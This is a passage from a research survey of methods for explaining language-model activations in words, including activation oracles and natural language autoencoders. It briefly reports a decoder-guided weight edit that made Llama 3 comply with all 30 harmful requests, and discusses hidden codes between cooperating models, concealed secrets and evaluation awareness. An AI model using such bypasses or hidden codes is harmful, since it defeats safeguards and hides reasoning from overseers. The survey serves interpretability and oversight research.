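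Grant and colleagues also show that an altered activation can leave behaviour unchanged in one context and change it in another. If this also holds for verbalisation, a sensible answer to one inspection prompt doesn't guarantee a sensible answer to the next. However, they did not test written explanations, and their examples of harm come from small constructed networks. They also have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

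### Why the failure is hard to see

The layers above the injection produce likely text, and the inspection prompt sets its form. If the prompt asks for the meaning of something, the decoder writes a definition, whether or not it can use the vector. For example, Pepper and colleagues injected the direction for one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary at three scales and recorded the descriptions. To score each description, they had a model write texts that fitted it and counted how many activated that entry.

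| Method | Scale | Description (shortened) | Texts that activated the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing label | none | The assistant should complete a code snippet | 2% |
| Untrained injection | 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| Untrained injection | 2 | A device or system that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| Untrained injection | 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% |
| Injection with a trained converter | 1 | Event listener and callback function definitions in code | 100% |
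| Injection with a trained converter | 2 | Code that defines a new event handler | 98% |
| Injection with a trained converter | 3 | Code that defines an event handling function | 100% |

A reader could not tell from the wording that the hill is a mistake. The second untrained description is close to the right idea, but a reader who didn't know the answer would have no reason to prefer it to the other two. Pepper and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked but not unique. The improvement over the existing labels was similarly large for only 30 of 4,541 entries in one validation set and 87 of 3,243 in another.

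Trying several scales is an easy check, since very different descriptions suggest that the decoder can't use the vector. Agreement between descriptions is weaker evidence that it can, because a trained decoder can be consistently uninformative. When Pepper and colleagues gave their trained converter a vector of zeros, which contains no information, the decoder wrote generic descriptions in the style of its training labels. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that their decoders often gave an answer even when their confidence was low, because nothing in training taught them to express uncertainty.

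A researcher could also examine the vector before reading the text. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, records normal activations for each component and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ (how the entries vary together). It then measures how far an altered activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which counts a deviation as large if normal activations vary little in that direction. By default, the library flags anything with D above 2, then checks whether the alteration substantially affected the model's score. A verbalisation tool could run the same check at its injection layer, but the threshold would have to be chosen carefully. For normally distributed vectors with d entries, the average of D² is d, so an ordinary activation with 4,096 entries has a distance of about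 64 unless the software rescales it. A large distance shows only that a vector is unusual, and the description may still be right.

### Amplification

The simplest remedy for a vector that is too short is to scale it up. *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) does this for MLP outputs, the vectors that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Patchscopes could usually describe the residual stream before and after the MLP output was added, but almost never the MLP output itself. For "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales", it described the MLP output as "Tesla, Car Company". Jacobi and Niv suspected that the features in the vector were too weak for the decoder, so they injected α · mlp, with α greater than 1. The description became "Royalty Title of a Woman".

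For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the description of the MLP output at layer 5 changed with the multiplier:

| α | Description |
|---|---|
| 3 | Chemical Compound |
| 9 | Rock band |
| 12 | Band from California |

Amplification also helped with some complete activations. At layer 4, Patchscopes described the activation for "Great" in "Alexander the Great" as Barack Obama. Multiplying the activation by 3 produced "Ancient Greek king", a description that Patchscopes reached only two layers later without amplification.

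These examples show that some unreadable vectors contain usable information, but the multiplier α is hard to choose. Too large a value distorts the vector and makes the description worse. Jacobi and Niv's software selects α by scoring how similar the description is to a reference text. If the reference is the expected answer, the researcher has to know that answer already. If it is the source text, the selection favours descriptions that repeat the source.

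Their larger comparison has a similar weakness. It covered layers 1 to 7 and counted a description as correct if its similarity score exceeded 0.3, a threshold they chose from experience. Superscopes could use multipliers of 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15, and Patchscopes corresponds to a multiplier of 1, so the best Superscopes result can't be worse than the Patchscopes result. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often someone would pick the right multiplier for an activation whose content they don't know.

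### Learning a correction

Pepper and colleagues learned the correction from examples. They kept the decoder frozen and trained a converter on pairs of vectors and labels, adjusting it until the decoder was likely to write the right label. Their main version is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is an offset, a vector that the converter adds to every input. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, this makes 4,097 trainable numbers. They compared it with simpler and more complex converters on dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders. The loss measures how unlikely the decoder finds the correct labels for vectors that were not in the training set, so lower is better.

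| Converter | Trainable numbers | Loss on new vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale α only | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scale and offset | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Scale, offset and a small matrix (rank 64) | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full matrix and offset | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

Multiplying all vectors by the same scale helps very little, while adding the offset accounts for about 85% of the best converter's improvement. This suggests that vector length is only a small part of the mismatch. An offset can move every vector into a region that the decoder handles better, and it may supply some of the common content that dictionary directions and difference vectors lack.

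However, the 85% also includes learning what labels look like. The loss depends on the exact words, so an offset can lower it by making the decoder write short descriptions in the right style, even if they are no more accurate. When Pepper and colleagues trained a converter on labels in capital letters, the descriptions came out in capitals. Their separate tests of accuracy are more convincing. In one, they embedded each description of a Wikipedia topic as a vector and searched for the closest topic. The correct topic came first in 79.4% of cases with the scale and offset, against 1.3% without training. Every method had six attempts at different scales.

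The converter is also subject to distribution shift. After training on dictionary directions, it ranked the correct topic first for less than 9% of the Wikipedia difference vectors. The full matrix, trained on the Wikipedia vectors, reached 93.7% on Wikipedia topics but did worse than no training on dictionary directions, where 22.1% of generated texts activated the right entry, against 30.1% without training. Over 90% of the variation among the Wikipedia vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, so the matrix had learned a mapping for only a small part of the space. The dictionary directions spread over nearly all of the space, but when the matrix was trained on them, it largely memorised the examples.

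Converters trained on such clean vectors can still extract some information from ordinary activations. Pepper and colleagues used 500 two-step questions, such as the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned the unstated middle step, Plato. The trained converter found it for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% for untrained injection. But the researchers generated ten descriptions for every token at every layer and counted a question as solved if any one of them mentioned the middle step. Among questions that both methods solved, only 4.26% of the trained converter's descriptions named the right person or thing. A researcher who didn't already know the answer would have to pick it out from the other descriptions.

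### Adding the vector instead of replacing

Karvonen and colleagues handle length with a formula, applied separately to each vector. Here h is the vector already at the placeholder's position and v is the activation to be explained:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h, the vector already in the slot. The result is then added to h. As an example with invented numbers, let h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (80, −60), which has length 100. The direction of v is (0.8, −0.6), which becomes (4, −3) at length 5, so h′ = (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1), with a length of about 7.1. Replacing h with v directly would put a vector 20 times as long as h in the slot.

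Whatever the length of v, the sum can't be more than twice as long as h. A decoder can therefore accept vectors from very different sources without anyone tuning a scale for each. Karvonen and colleagues gave their activation oracles differences between the activations of two models, a kind of vector the oracles hadn't been trained on. The oracles did about as well as an existing method that needed its strength setting tuned over roughly 100 trial outputs.

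The formula discards the length of v, so the decoder receives the same input for two activations that point the same way, even if one is much longer. The placeholder's own vector also remains in the sum, and the decoder has to learn to separate the two parts. In the example, the sum (7, 1) points 45 degrees away from v. Some newer oracles inject more strongly. Matching the length also leaves v in the source layer's format, which is one reason these decoders still need training.

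Karvonen and colleagues switched to addition because, when they trained with replacement, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew much longer before reaching the injection layer. They grew by a factor of 20 when injection came after the first layer and by 100,000 when it came after the second. The growth in the second case was similar for all three open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. This probably happens because replacement discards the placeholder's vector, so little in training keeps its length normal. Any method that scales the injected vector to match that length would make it enormous too. This is good evidence that replacement can make training unstable, but Karvonen and colleagues did not compare how accurate the two methods' explanations were.

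When Karvonen and colleagues injected activations into Llama 3.3 70B after the first layer instead of the second, scores fell by 1 to 11 points across three tasks. The 11-point drop was on a task where a model follows an encoded instruction that it has learned not to reveal. That drop is larger than the final oracle's lead on the same task, where it scored 59% and the best earlier method that uses a model's internals scored 52%. Karvonen and colleagues had expected the later layer to work better because it gives the trained weights more room to adapt. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, however, they found no significant difference in training loss between the two layers, and they did not run the three tasks on those models. Earlier work on LatentQA had found the first layer best.

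Replacement can work if the activation's length is controlled. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces the vector at layer 0 with an activation rescaled to a fixed length, and it performed well on several tests. But its training also differed in other ways, such as updating all of the model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, so we can't tell from its results whether adding or replacing is better.

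## What changes when the decoder is trained to answer questions about activations?

Amplification, learned converters and length matching all change the injected vector, whereas training changes the decoder. Researchers inject many activations into a copy of the explained model, ask a question about each one, and adjust the copy's weights until it tends to answer correctly. Activations then become a normal input format for the decoder, much as some language models learn to process images alongside text. This directly addresses distribution shift, because the training data include the kind of vector that the decoder's layers had never received before. The benefit covers only activations and questions that resemble the training examples.

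The training objective is the standard one for language models. Each example consists of an activation h, a question q and a correct answer a, and training lowers the loss

L = −log p(a | h, q)

Here p(a | h, q) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct answer. The loss is 0 if this probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls. Training updates the decoder and leaves the explained model's weights unchanged.

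The answers used for training are hard to obtain because nobody can look at an activation and write down what it contains. They have to come from what researchers already know about the text that produced the activation.

### LatentQA

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first released in December 2024) gets answers to train on by putting instructions into the prompt. In one example, the prompt is "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and the reply is "It be blue, matey". A stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the dialogue, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues then record the explained model's activations for the dialogue, inject them in front of the question, and train the decoder to write the answer.

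If the decoder always received the activations for the instruction, it could learn to answer by picking out the word "pirate". In many examples, Pan and colleagues therefore inject only the activations for the user's question about the sky, or for that question and the reply. Attention has already copied information about the instruction into these later activations. In early experiments with a more naively built dataset, the decoder often failed to generalise.

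The final dataset has 16,732 entries. In 4,670 of them the instruction sets a goal, in 3,359 it sets a persona, and in 8,703 the prompt contains information to ask about. o1-preview also wrote the dialogues, because it follows instructions more faithfully than Llama 3, the model being explained. The answers therefore describe what an assistant that obeyed the instruction would do, and they may be wrong for Llama 3's activations when Llama 3 would have ignored the instruction.

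The decoder starts as a copy of the explained model, and a LoRA adapter holds everything it learns. Pan and colleagues trained decoders for 25 combinations of source layer and injection layer in Llama 3 8B, numbering layers from 0, and measured the loss on new questions. These are some of the results:

| Layer that supplied the activation | Loss when injected at layer 0 | Loss when injected at the same layer |
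|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.114 | 1.024 |
| 15 | 1.013 | 1.076 |
| 22 | 1.039 | 1.168 |
| 30 | 1.067 | 1.261 |

Injecting a vector into the layer it came from gave a higher loss in three of these four cases, even though it avoids the mismatch between layers. A late injection leaves few layers to process the vector, which apparently raises a trained decoder's loss more than the mismatch does. Pan and colleagues chose to read from layer 15 and inject at layer 0, although injecting at layer 7 was almost as good (1.017).

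In one comparison of the trained decoder with untrained methods, Llama 3 8B was told to pretend to be one of 25 famous people or characters, and the decoder received only Llama's activations for the user's messages. GPT-4 then matched the decoder's answers to the list of names. SelfIE, an untrained method, was 76 percentage points less accurate than the trained decoder on this list and 77.3 points less accurate on a harder list of only scientists. When GPT-4 instead guessed the persona from the whole dialogue, including the replies, it was 2.7 points behind the decoder on the first list and 18.7 points behind on the scientists, whose replies can sound alike.

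Smaller versions of Llama 3 did worse at explaining their own activations. The 3-billion-parameter version identified 88% of the scientists, and the 1-billion version only 12%. The model being explained and the decoder were both smaller in this test, so the smaller model's activations may have held less information, or its decoder may have been worse at using them.

On six of the fact-retrieval tasks from the Patchscopes paper, the trained decoder averaged 70% accuracy and Patchscopes 32%, both with Llama 3 8B. Pan and colleagues also report that the decoder beat linear probes by 32 points. But they copied the probe scores from the Patchscopes paper, where the probes used GPT-J's activations, so the two methods were tested on different models.

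Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to change the explained model's behaviour. Given a question and a desired answer, they calculated how the activations would have to change for the decoder to give that answer, and adjusted the explained model's weights accordingly. When the desired answer described a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist, Llama 3 complied with all 30 harmful requests in a test set, up from none before. This suggests that the decoder's answers depend on features that affect the explained model's behaviour. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder is reliable, but they acknowledge that it may still hallucinate, because nobody has the true answers to questions about activations.

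Two months before LatentQA, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, had trained a decoder to answer yes-or-no questions about activations. They trained it on tasks including sentiment, emotion and language identification, then tested whether it could tell that the explained model was lying. Accuracy was about 75% after training on film-review sentiment alone, but only about 50%, which is chance, when they added emotion and language identification. Each average comes from two runs, so the exact ranking of the training mixtures means little. They conclude that their decoders generalise well, which is generous given how much the result depended on the mixture of datasets.

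### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a decoder that could answer almost any question about an activation, and they call the result an activation oracle. They kept the approach of LatentQA but used far more data of more varied kinds. The inspection prompt gives the number of the source layer, then one placeholder for each activation, then a question. For three activations from a film review, it could be:

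Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The three separate question marks are the placeholders. A user can inject one activation or a whole sequence and can ask anything. The roughly one million training examples, about 65 million tokens, are of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | Sample question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | Question-answer pairs from LatentQA |
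| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | "Is this a negative review?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Nearby tokens | 600,000 | What are the next 10 tokens? | The text itself |

A system prompt is the instruction that a developer gives a chat model before the conversation starts. The classification data cover true and false statements, sentiment, gender, logical consequence, named entities, verb tense and factual relations. In the nearby-token task, the decoder receives activations for one stretch of text and predicts tokens before or after it. This task needs no labels because the answers are already in the text, half of which came from web pages and half from recorded chats. The paper's main text gives a limit of 20 tokens for both the stretch and the prediction, but its appendix gives a limit of 50.

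Several details of the training data are meant to prevent shortcuts. A decoder given the activations for a whole sentence could often solve a classification task by recovering the words, so two-thirds of the classification examples contain a single activation. Karvonen and colleagues varied the position of that activation within the last few tokens, because decoders trained on one fixed position generalised poorly. A third of all examples come from each of three depths, 25%, 50% and 75% of the way up the explained model.

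Training the decoder takes little compute by the standards of language models. It took 12 hours on one H100 processor for Gemma 2 9B and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama 3.3 70B. The activations don't need to be stored, because the decoder is the explained model plus an adapter. The software switches the adapter off to get the activations, then switches it on again.

Karvonen and colleagues tested generalisation on seven classification datasets left out of training. The questions included whether a headline was about China, whether a sentence was in a given language, and whether its subject was singular or plural. Each test supplied one activation. The oracles outperformed both the untrained models, which were close to chance, and decoders trained only on system prompts. However, some of the new tasks resemble the training tasks. Asking whether a headline is about China is similar to asking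 whether a text mentions London, which is a training question. The result is good evidence that oracles can handle new data and somewhat different questions, but weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar kinds of question.

The oracles' scores on these tasks also stayed high for activations from 33% and 66% of the explained model's depth, which were not in the training data. Scores fell sharply for activations from the very bottom and from 10% depth. Early layers may contain less of the relevant information, or the oracles may be unable to read them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

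### Variety or quantity?

Karvonen and colleagues trained some decoders on system prompts alone, some on system prompts and classification, and some on both plus nearby-token prediction. They compared the decoders on twelve combinations of explained model and test, some involving fine-tuned models with secrets. Decoders trained on all three kinds of data did best in ten combinations and were within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Decoders trained on less varied data were also less stable. On one test, a decoder trained only on system prompts scored 91% at its best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and 65% at the next best.

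Each added dataset made the training data both larger and more varied. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained three oracles for Qwen3-8B:

- one on 400,000 system-prompt and classification examples
- one on 400,000 examples from the full mixture, of which 60% were nearby-token prediction
- one on the full million

When both had 400,000 training examples, the oracle trained on the full mixture beat the one trained on the narrower mixture on most measures, even though it had far fewer examples with written questions and labelled answers. The oracle trained on a million examples of the full mixture did best overall, so more data helped too. The evidence that variety helps is limited, because the experiment added only one task, predicting nearby text, for one model. That task may be unusually useful for training, and adding a different one might not have the same effect.

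Karvonen and colleagues generated explanations of about 45,000 sparse autoencoder features, at a cost of roughly $1,000, and trained oracles on them. The results were mixed, so they left this data out.

### Building better oracles

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to reduce two common faults in oracles, hallucinations and answers too vague to be shown false. They attribute part of the problem to the LatentQA questions. They argue that many of the answers are hard to retrieve from the activations, which rewards guessing. The questions also concern details of a prompt rather than the explained model's own reasoning.

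For their replacement, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) from the explained model. Sonnet split it in two and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

They made a similar change to nearby-token prediction, replacing web text with text the explained model had written, known as on-policy data. The decoder can predict web text mostly by knowing what came before, but to predict the model's own words it could also need to read from its activations what the model is about to do.

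Their benchmark, AObench, combines eleven tests into one score, adjusted for chance. They measured most of the changes separately, on oracles for Qwen3-8B that each trained on 50 million tokens:

| Change | Effect on AObench |
|---|---|
| New conversational data in place of LatentQA | 0.244 → 0.310 |
| On-policy text for nearby-token prediction | 0.244 → 0.274 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 | +0.025 |
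| Activations from layers 21 to 25 together | +0.05 |
| Injection at twice the strength | Small gain |
| All changes combined | 0.244 → 0.435 |

The stronger injection helped more with hallucination, raising the score from 79% to 85% (higher is better). Supplying activations from more token positions also reduced hallucinations, roughly in proportion to the number of positions. In one test, an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score is higher than Qwen3-8B's when it was asked the same question about the full text, but it is still low.

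Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. They also note that the on-policy comparison is confounded, because the new conversational data are on-policy too. They designed both the training data and the benchmark, and both draw on the explained model's reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from a closer match between training and test.

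Their attempts at more specialised training mostly failed. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Training on a language model's judgments of answer quality gave unstable results because those judgments were unreliable.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that receives activations from every layer of the explained model, each injected into the corresponding layer of the decoder. This removes the mismatch between layers, but the activations still come from a different text than the question that follows them. The oracle's training examples include questions about the user, predictions of the explained model's replies, and ordinary web text.

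### What training leaves unsettled

Training data can limit what an oracle reports as well as extend it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that concealed a secret word. In the clearest case, these oracles named the word 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. More training on a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee better explanations of that model.

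Answers also depend on how the user words the question. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen often default to "No". On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, yet the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Unbalanced labels alone don't explain the default, because Karvonen and colleagues had balanced "Yes" and "No" in their classification data. The order of options can matter too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeat the question with the options reversed to offset recency bias, a tendency to favour the last option.

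The loss function helps explain why oracles answer even when they have no basis for an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" is "formal" in 40% of the training examples, "friendly" in 35% and "sarcastic" in 25%. If an activation contains no information about tone, the decoder minimizes its average loss by giving the three answers these same probabilities. Its most likely answer is then "formal", which is also what it would write for an activation that clearly represented a formal tone.

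Better training data have fewer questions about things the activation doesn't contain, but a user can always ask one. Bauer and colleagues report that their improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

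## Can a model learn to explain activations without labelled answers?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the need for known answers the main limitation of supervised decoders such as activation oracles, because it keeps the training data narrow and makes the decoders rely heavily on generalisation. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains without known answers. One model turns an activation into text, a second model turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards a close match with the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

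### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model being explained, while the original model stays frozen. The first copy, the verbalizer, is the decoder model. It always receives the same inspection prompt, which asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector and contains a placeholder token for that vector. The software multiplies the activation by a fixed factor and replaces the placeholder's embedding with the result, and the verbalizer then generates the snippets.

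In the open models, the fixed factor makes the injected vector much longer than an ordinary embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches the layers whose weights can process that kind of activation. The verbalizer is sensitive to the factor, which they set, as a rule of thumb, to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the source layer. In informal experiments, passing the activation through a learned matrix and offset before injecting it worked slightly better.

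The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. If the activation comes from layer 40 of 60, the reconstructor consists of the first 40 layers. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, which presents it as a text to summarise. The vector r at the last token of this prompt then goes through a learned matrix A and offset b:

ĥ = A r + b

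Here ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Cutting the copy at the explained layer gives r roughly the right format, but r is the state of a model that has read a description, while the original activation h came from processing the source text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), the two vectors lie in different regions of the same space, and the map moves one region onto the other.

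Each NLA covers a single layer. This layer is two-thirds of the way up the model for the three models in the main evaluations, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Both copies train to reduce the same loss, the average squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

In this formula, z is the explanation that the verbalizer writes for h, ĥ(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from z, and E is the average over many activations and explanations. All activations have length 1 at this stage.

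L is hard to interpret alone, because activations resemble each other and a reconstructor that always returned their average, h̄, would already come fairly close. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the loss with the error of that constant answer:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, each squared error is 0.0016 + 0.0784 = 0.08. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. It would be 0 if the reconstructor returned the average both times and 1 if it returned the exact vectors.

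### Why one part needs reinforcement learning

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. For each explanation, the training software has the correct output, the original activation, and can calculate how a small change to each weight would change the error.

The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it writes. A tiny change to its weights makes some words slightly more likely, but the words themselves can't change gradually, so the software can't trace the error back through them in the usual way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, in which it tries several explanations and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward for an explanation is the negative of its reconstruction error.

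For the open models, training used GRPO, a method that compares outputs within a group. Suppose the verbalizer writes four explanations of one activation, and their squared errors are 0.30, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.27. The average is 0.25, so training makes the second explanation more likely and the first and last less likely. The reconstructor takes one regression step on the same explanations, and each update treats the other model as fixed.

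The reward says nothing about readable English, so a second term discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its initial way of writing:

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖² − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p is the verbalizer's current probability distribution over next tokens, and p₀ is its distribution before reinforcement learning began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two are equal and grows as they become more different, and β sets the weight of this term. This formula leaves out a logarithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply to the error. They added it to handle unusually long activations in Gemma, an open model from Google, but it became unnecessary once they scaled all activations to length 1. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the explanations were considerably better written at the same FVE.

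### The warm start

The penalty only helps if the verbalizer already writes sensible descriptions, which an untrained copy can't do. In early experiments without any preparation, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a round of supervised training. They cut off text snippets at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the truncated text. The verbalizer learns to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

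Opus 4.5 is asked for the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next token, rather than a plain summary, and to concentrate on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut-off. One text, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off in the middle of the dynasty's name. Opus noted that the name needed completing, that the story was moving on to a meeting the next day, and that the text was in the style of a formal chronicle.

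These descriptions are a kind of label, written by a model that saw the text but never the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions introduce unknown biases. To limit these biases, they used mostly web-like text for the warm start, because with chat transcripts Opus would have had to guess at an assistant's thoughts. The explanations keep the descriptions' style of short paragraphs with topic headings throughout the later training.

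The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount, and large gains take a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. That is more than six times what the activation oracle for the larger Llama 3.3 70B needed, although the oracle trained on newer processors. Once trained, the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to explain each token of a long transcript.

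Anyone can try two of the released NLAs, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, on the Neuronpedia website. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) injected dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders there, without further training, and sometimes got reasonable descriptions. They call the experiment unscientific and don't know why it works. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NLA can also stay usable on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained to explain.

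### What improves during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations become more informative as the FVE rises. They used five tasks in which a language model had to answer from the explanation alone, and they knew the right answers from how they had built the texts. In one task, the text contained about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The marked options were either all correct or all wrong, and the model had to tell which from the explanation.

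Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On the classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% after the warm start to 86% at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the remaining information may be missing from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also point out that a model with the full source text would probably do well on all five tasks. The scores therefore track progress within a training run but don't show that an NLA is better than reading the text.

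The FVE is not a good way to compare NLAs for different models either. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for the two Haiku models throughout training, yet it scored highest on four of the five tasks.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters and used a stricter test of information. They took the explanation of the activation for a text such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and the explanation for a near twin, such as "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model had to say who lent the book in the original text, and they compared the probability it gave to the right answer with each explanation. An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book gives no advantage on this test. After the warm start, the correct answer was typically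 two to three times as probable with the right explanation as with the twin's, and within a few hundred training steps this factor was between 3 and 11. Training therefore adds details specific to the text as well as its general topic.

Meanwhile, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw writing quality fall steadily, which they find unsurprising because training does not reward good writing. In the reruns by Lek and colleagues, the number of writing defects per explanation, such as unfinished sentences or two conflicting names for one person, rose by 0.71 to 1.00 during training. False claims about the source text also became more common in the reruns, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found their rate high but roughly flat.

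### NLAs as a starting point for oracles

If a verbalizer learns something general about interpreting activations, it should be a good starting point for an oracle that answers questions about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by taking four checkpoints from the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's training and training each further on LatentQA's questions and answers. One control had no earlier practice with activations. Another first learned the simpler task of reproducing the 1 to 50 tokens that came before an activation, using between 16,000 and 3 million text sequences.

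All the oracles that began as verbalizers beat the control that had no practice, so some of what they had learned transferred. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help. The version with only the warm start sometimes did better than later ones, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the supervised stage. The token-prediction start was often about as good as the NLA start and took much less compute. However, after 2 or 3 million sequences, its oracles stopped answering the multiple-choice questions and generated attempts at the preceding text instead.

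All of these oracles were unreliable. Rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and one oracle, asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical way to build a strong oracle. They value NLAs more for revealing information without being asked about it. A verbalizer always gets the same prompt, so the prompt gives no hint of the answer, whereas an oracle asked whether the model represents a user as Russian can guess from the question.

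### Could the explanations be a code?

Two models that train together can develop a private code, in which the verbalizer's text means one thing to the reconstructor and another, or nothing, to a human reader. Researchers call this steganography. The garbled text from runs without a warm start was an obvious case. A more worrying possibility is fluent English that hides information in its word order, punctuation or choice of synonyms.

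Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code in the wording by changing explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. A paraphrase should destroy such a code and make the FVE collapse. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly each time. The drop did not grow over training. Two other changes, a rewrite that removed contradictions and a summary in two or three sentences, lowered the FVE a lot, possibly more so late in training. Both delete content, so they expected a loss and don't count it as clear evidence of a code.

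These tests can find codes that depend on form. They would miss a code in which false but ordinary statements carry an agreed meaning, because a faithful French translation preserves the false statement. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small artificial settings. He generated stories and marketplace texts by filling slots in a fixed template, so he knew what each text contained. In all five runs with standard NLA training, the verbalizer made false statements about some slots and the reconstructor relied on them.

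To check whether these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the slots with suspected codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. The result shows that the standard training can produce such codes and that paraphrasing is not enough to rule them out. It doesn't show that the large NLAs contain them, since template texts have very little in common with Claude's training data.

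### An independent version

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, arrived at nearly the same design at about the same time. He compares it to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should give roughly the original sentence. Both models are LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, and the activations come from the middle of the network. As in activation oracles, the decoder receives the activation at layer 1, added to the vector already there. Chalnev first trains the decoder on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and token prediction, instead of written summaries, and then for 4,000 steps of GRPO with four descriptions for each activation.

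His reconstructions have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The variance of such vectors is at most 1, so the FVE is at most 0.6.

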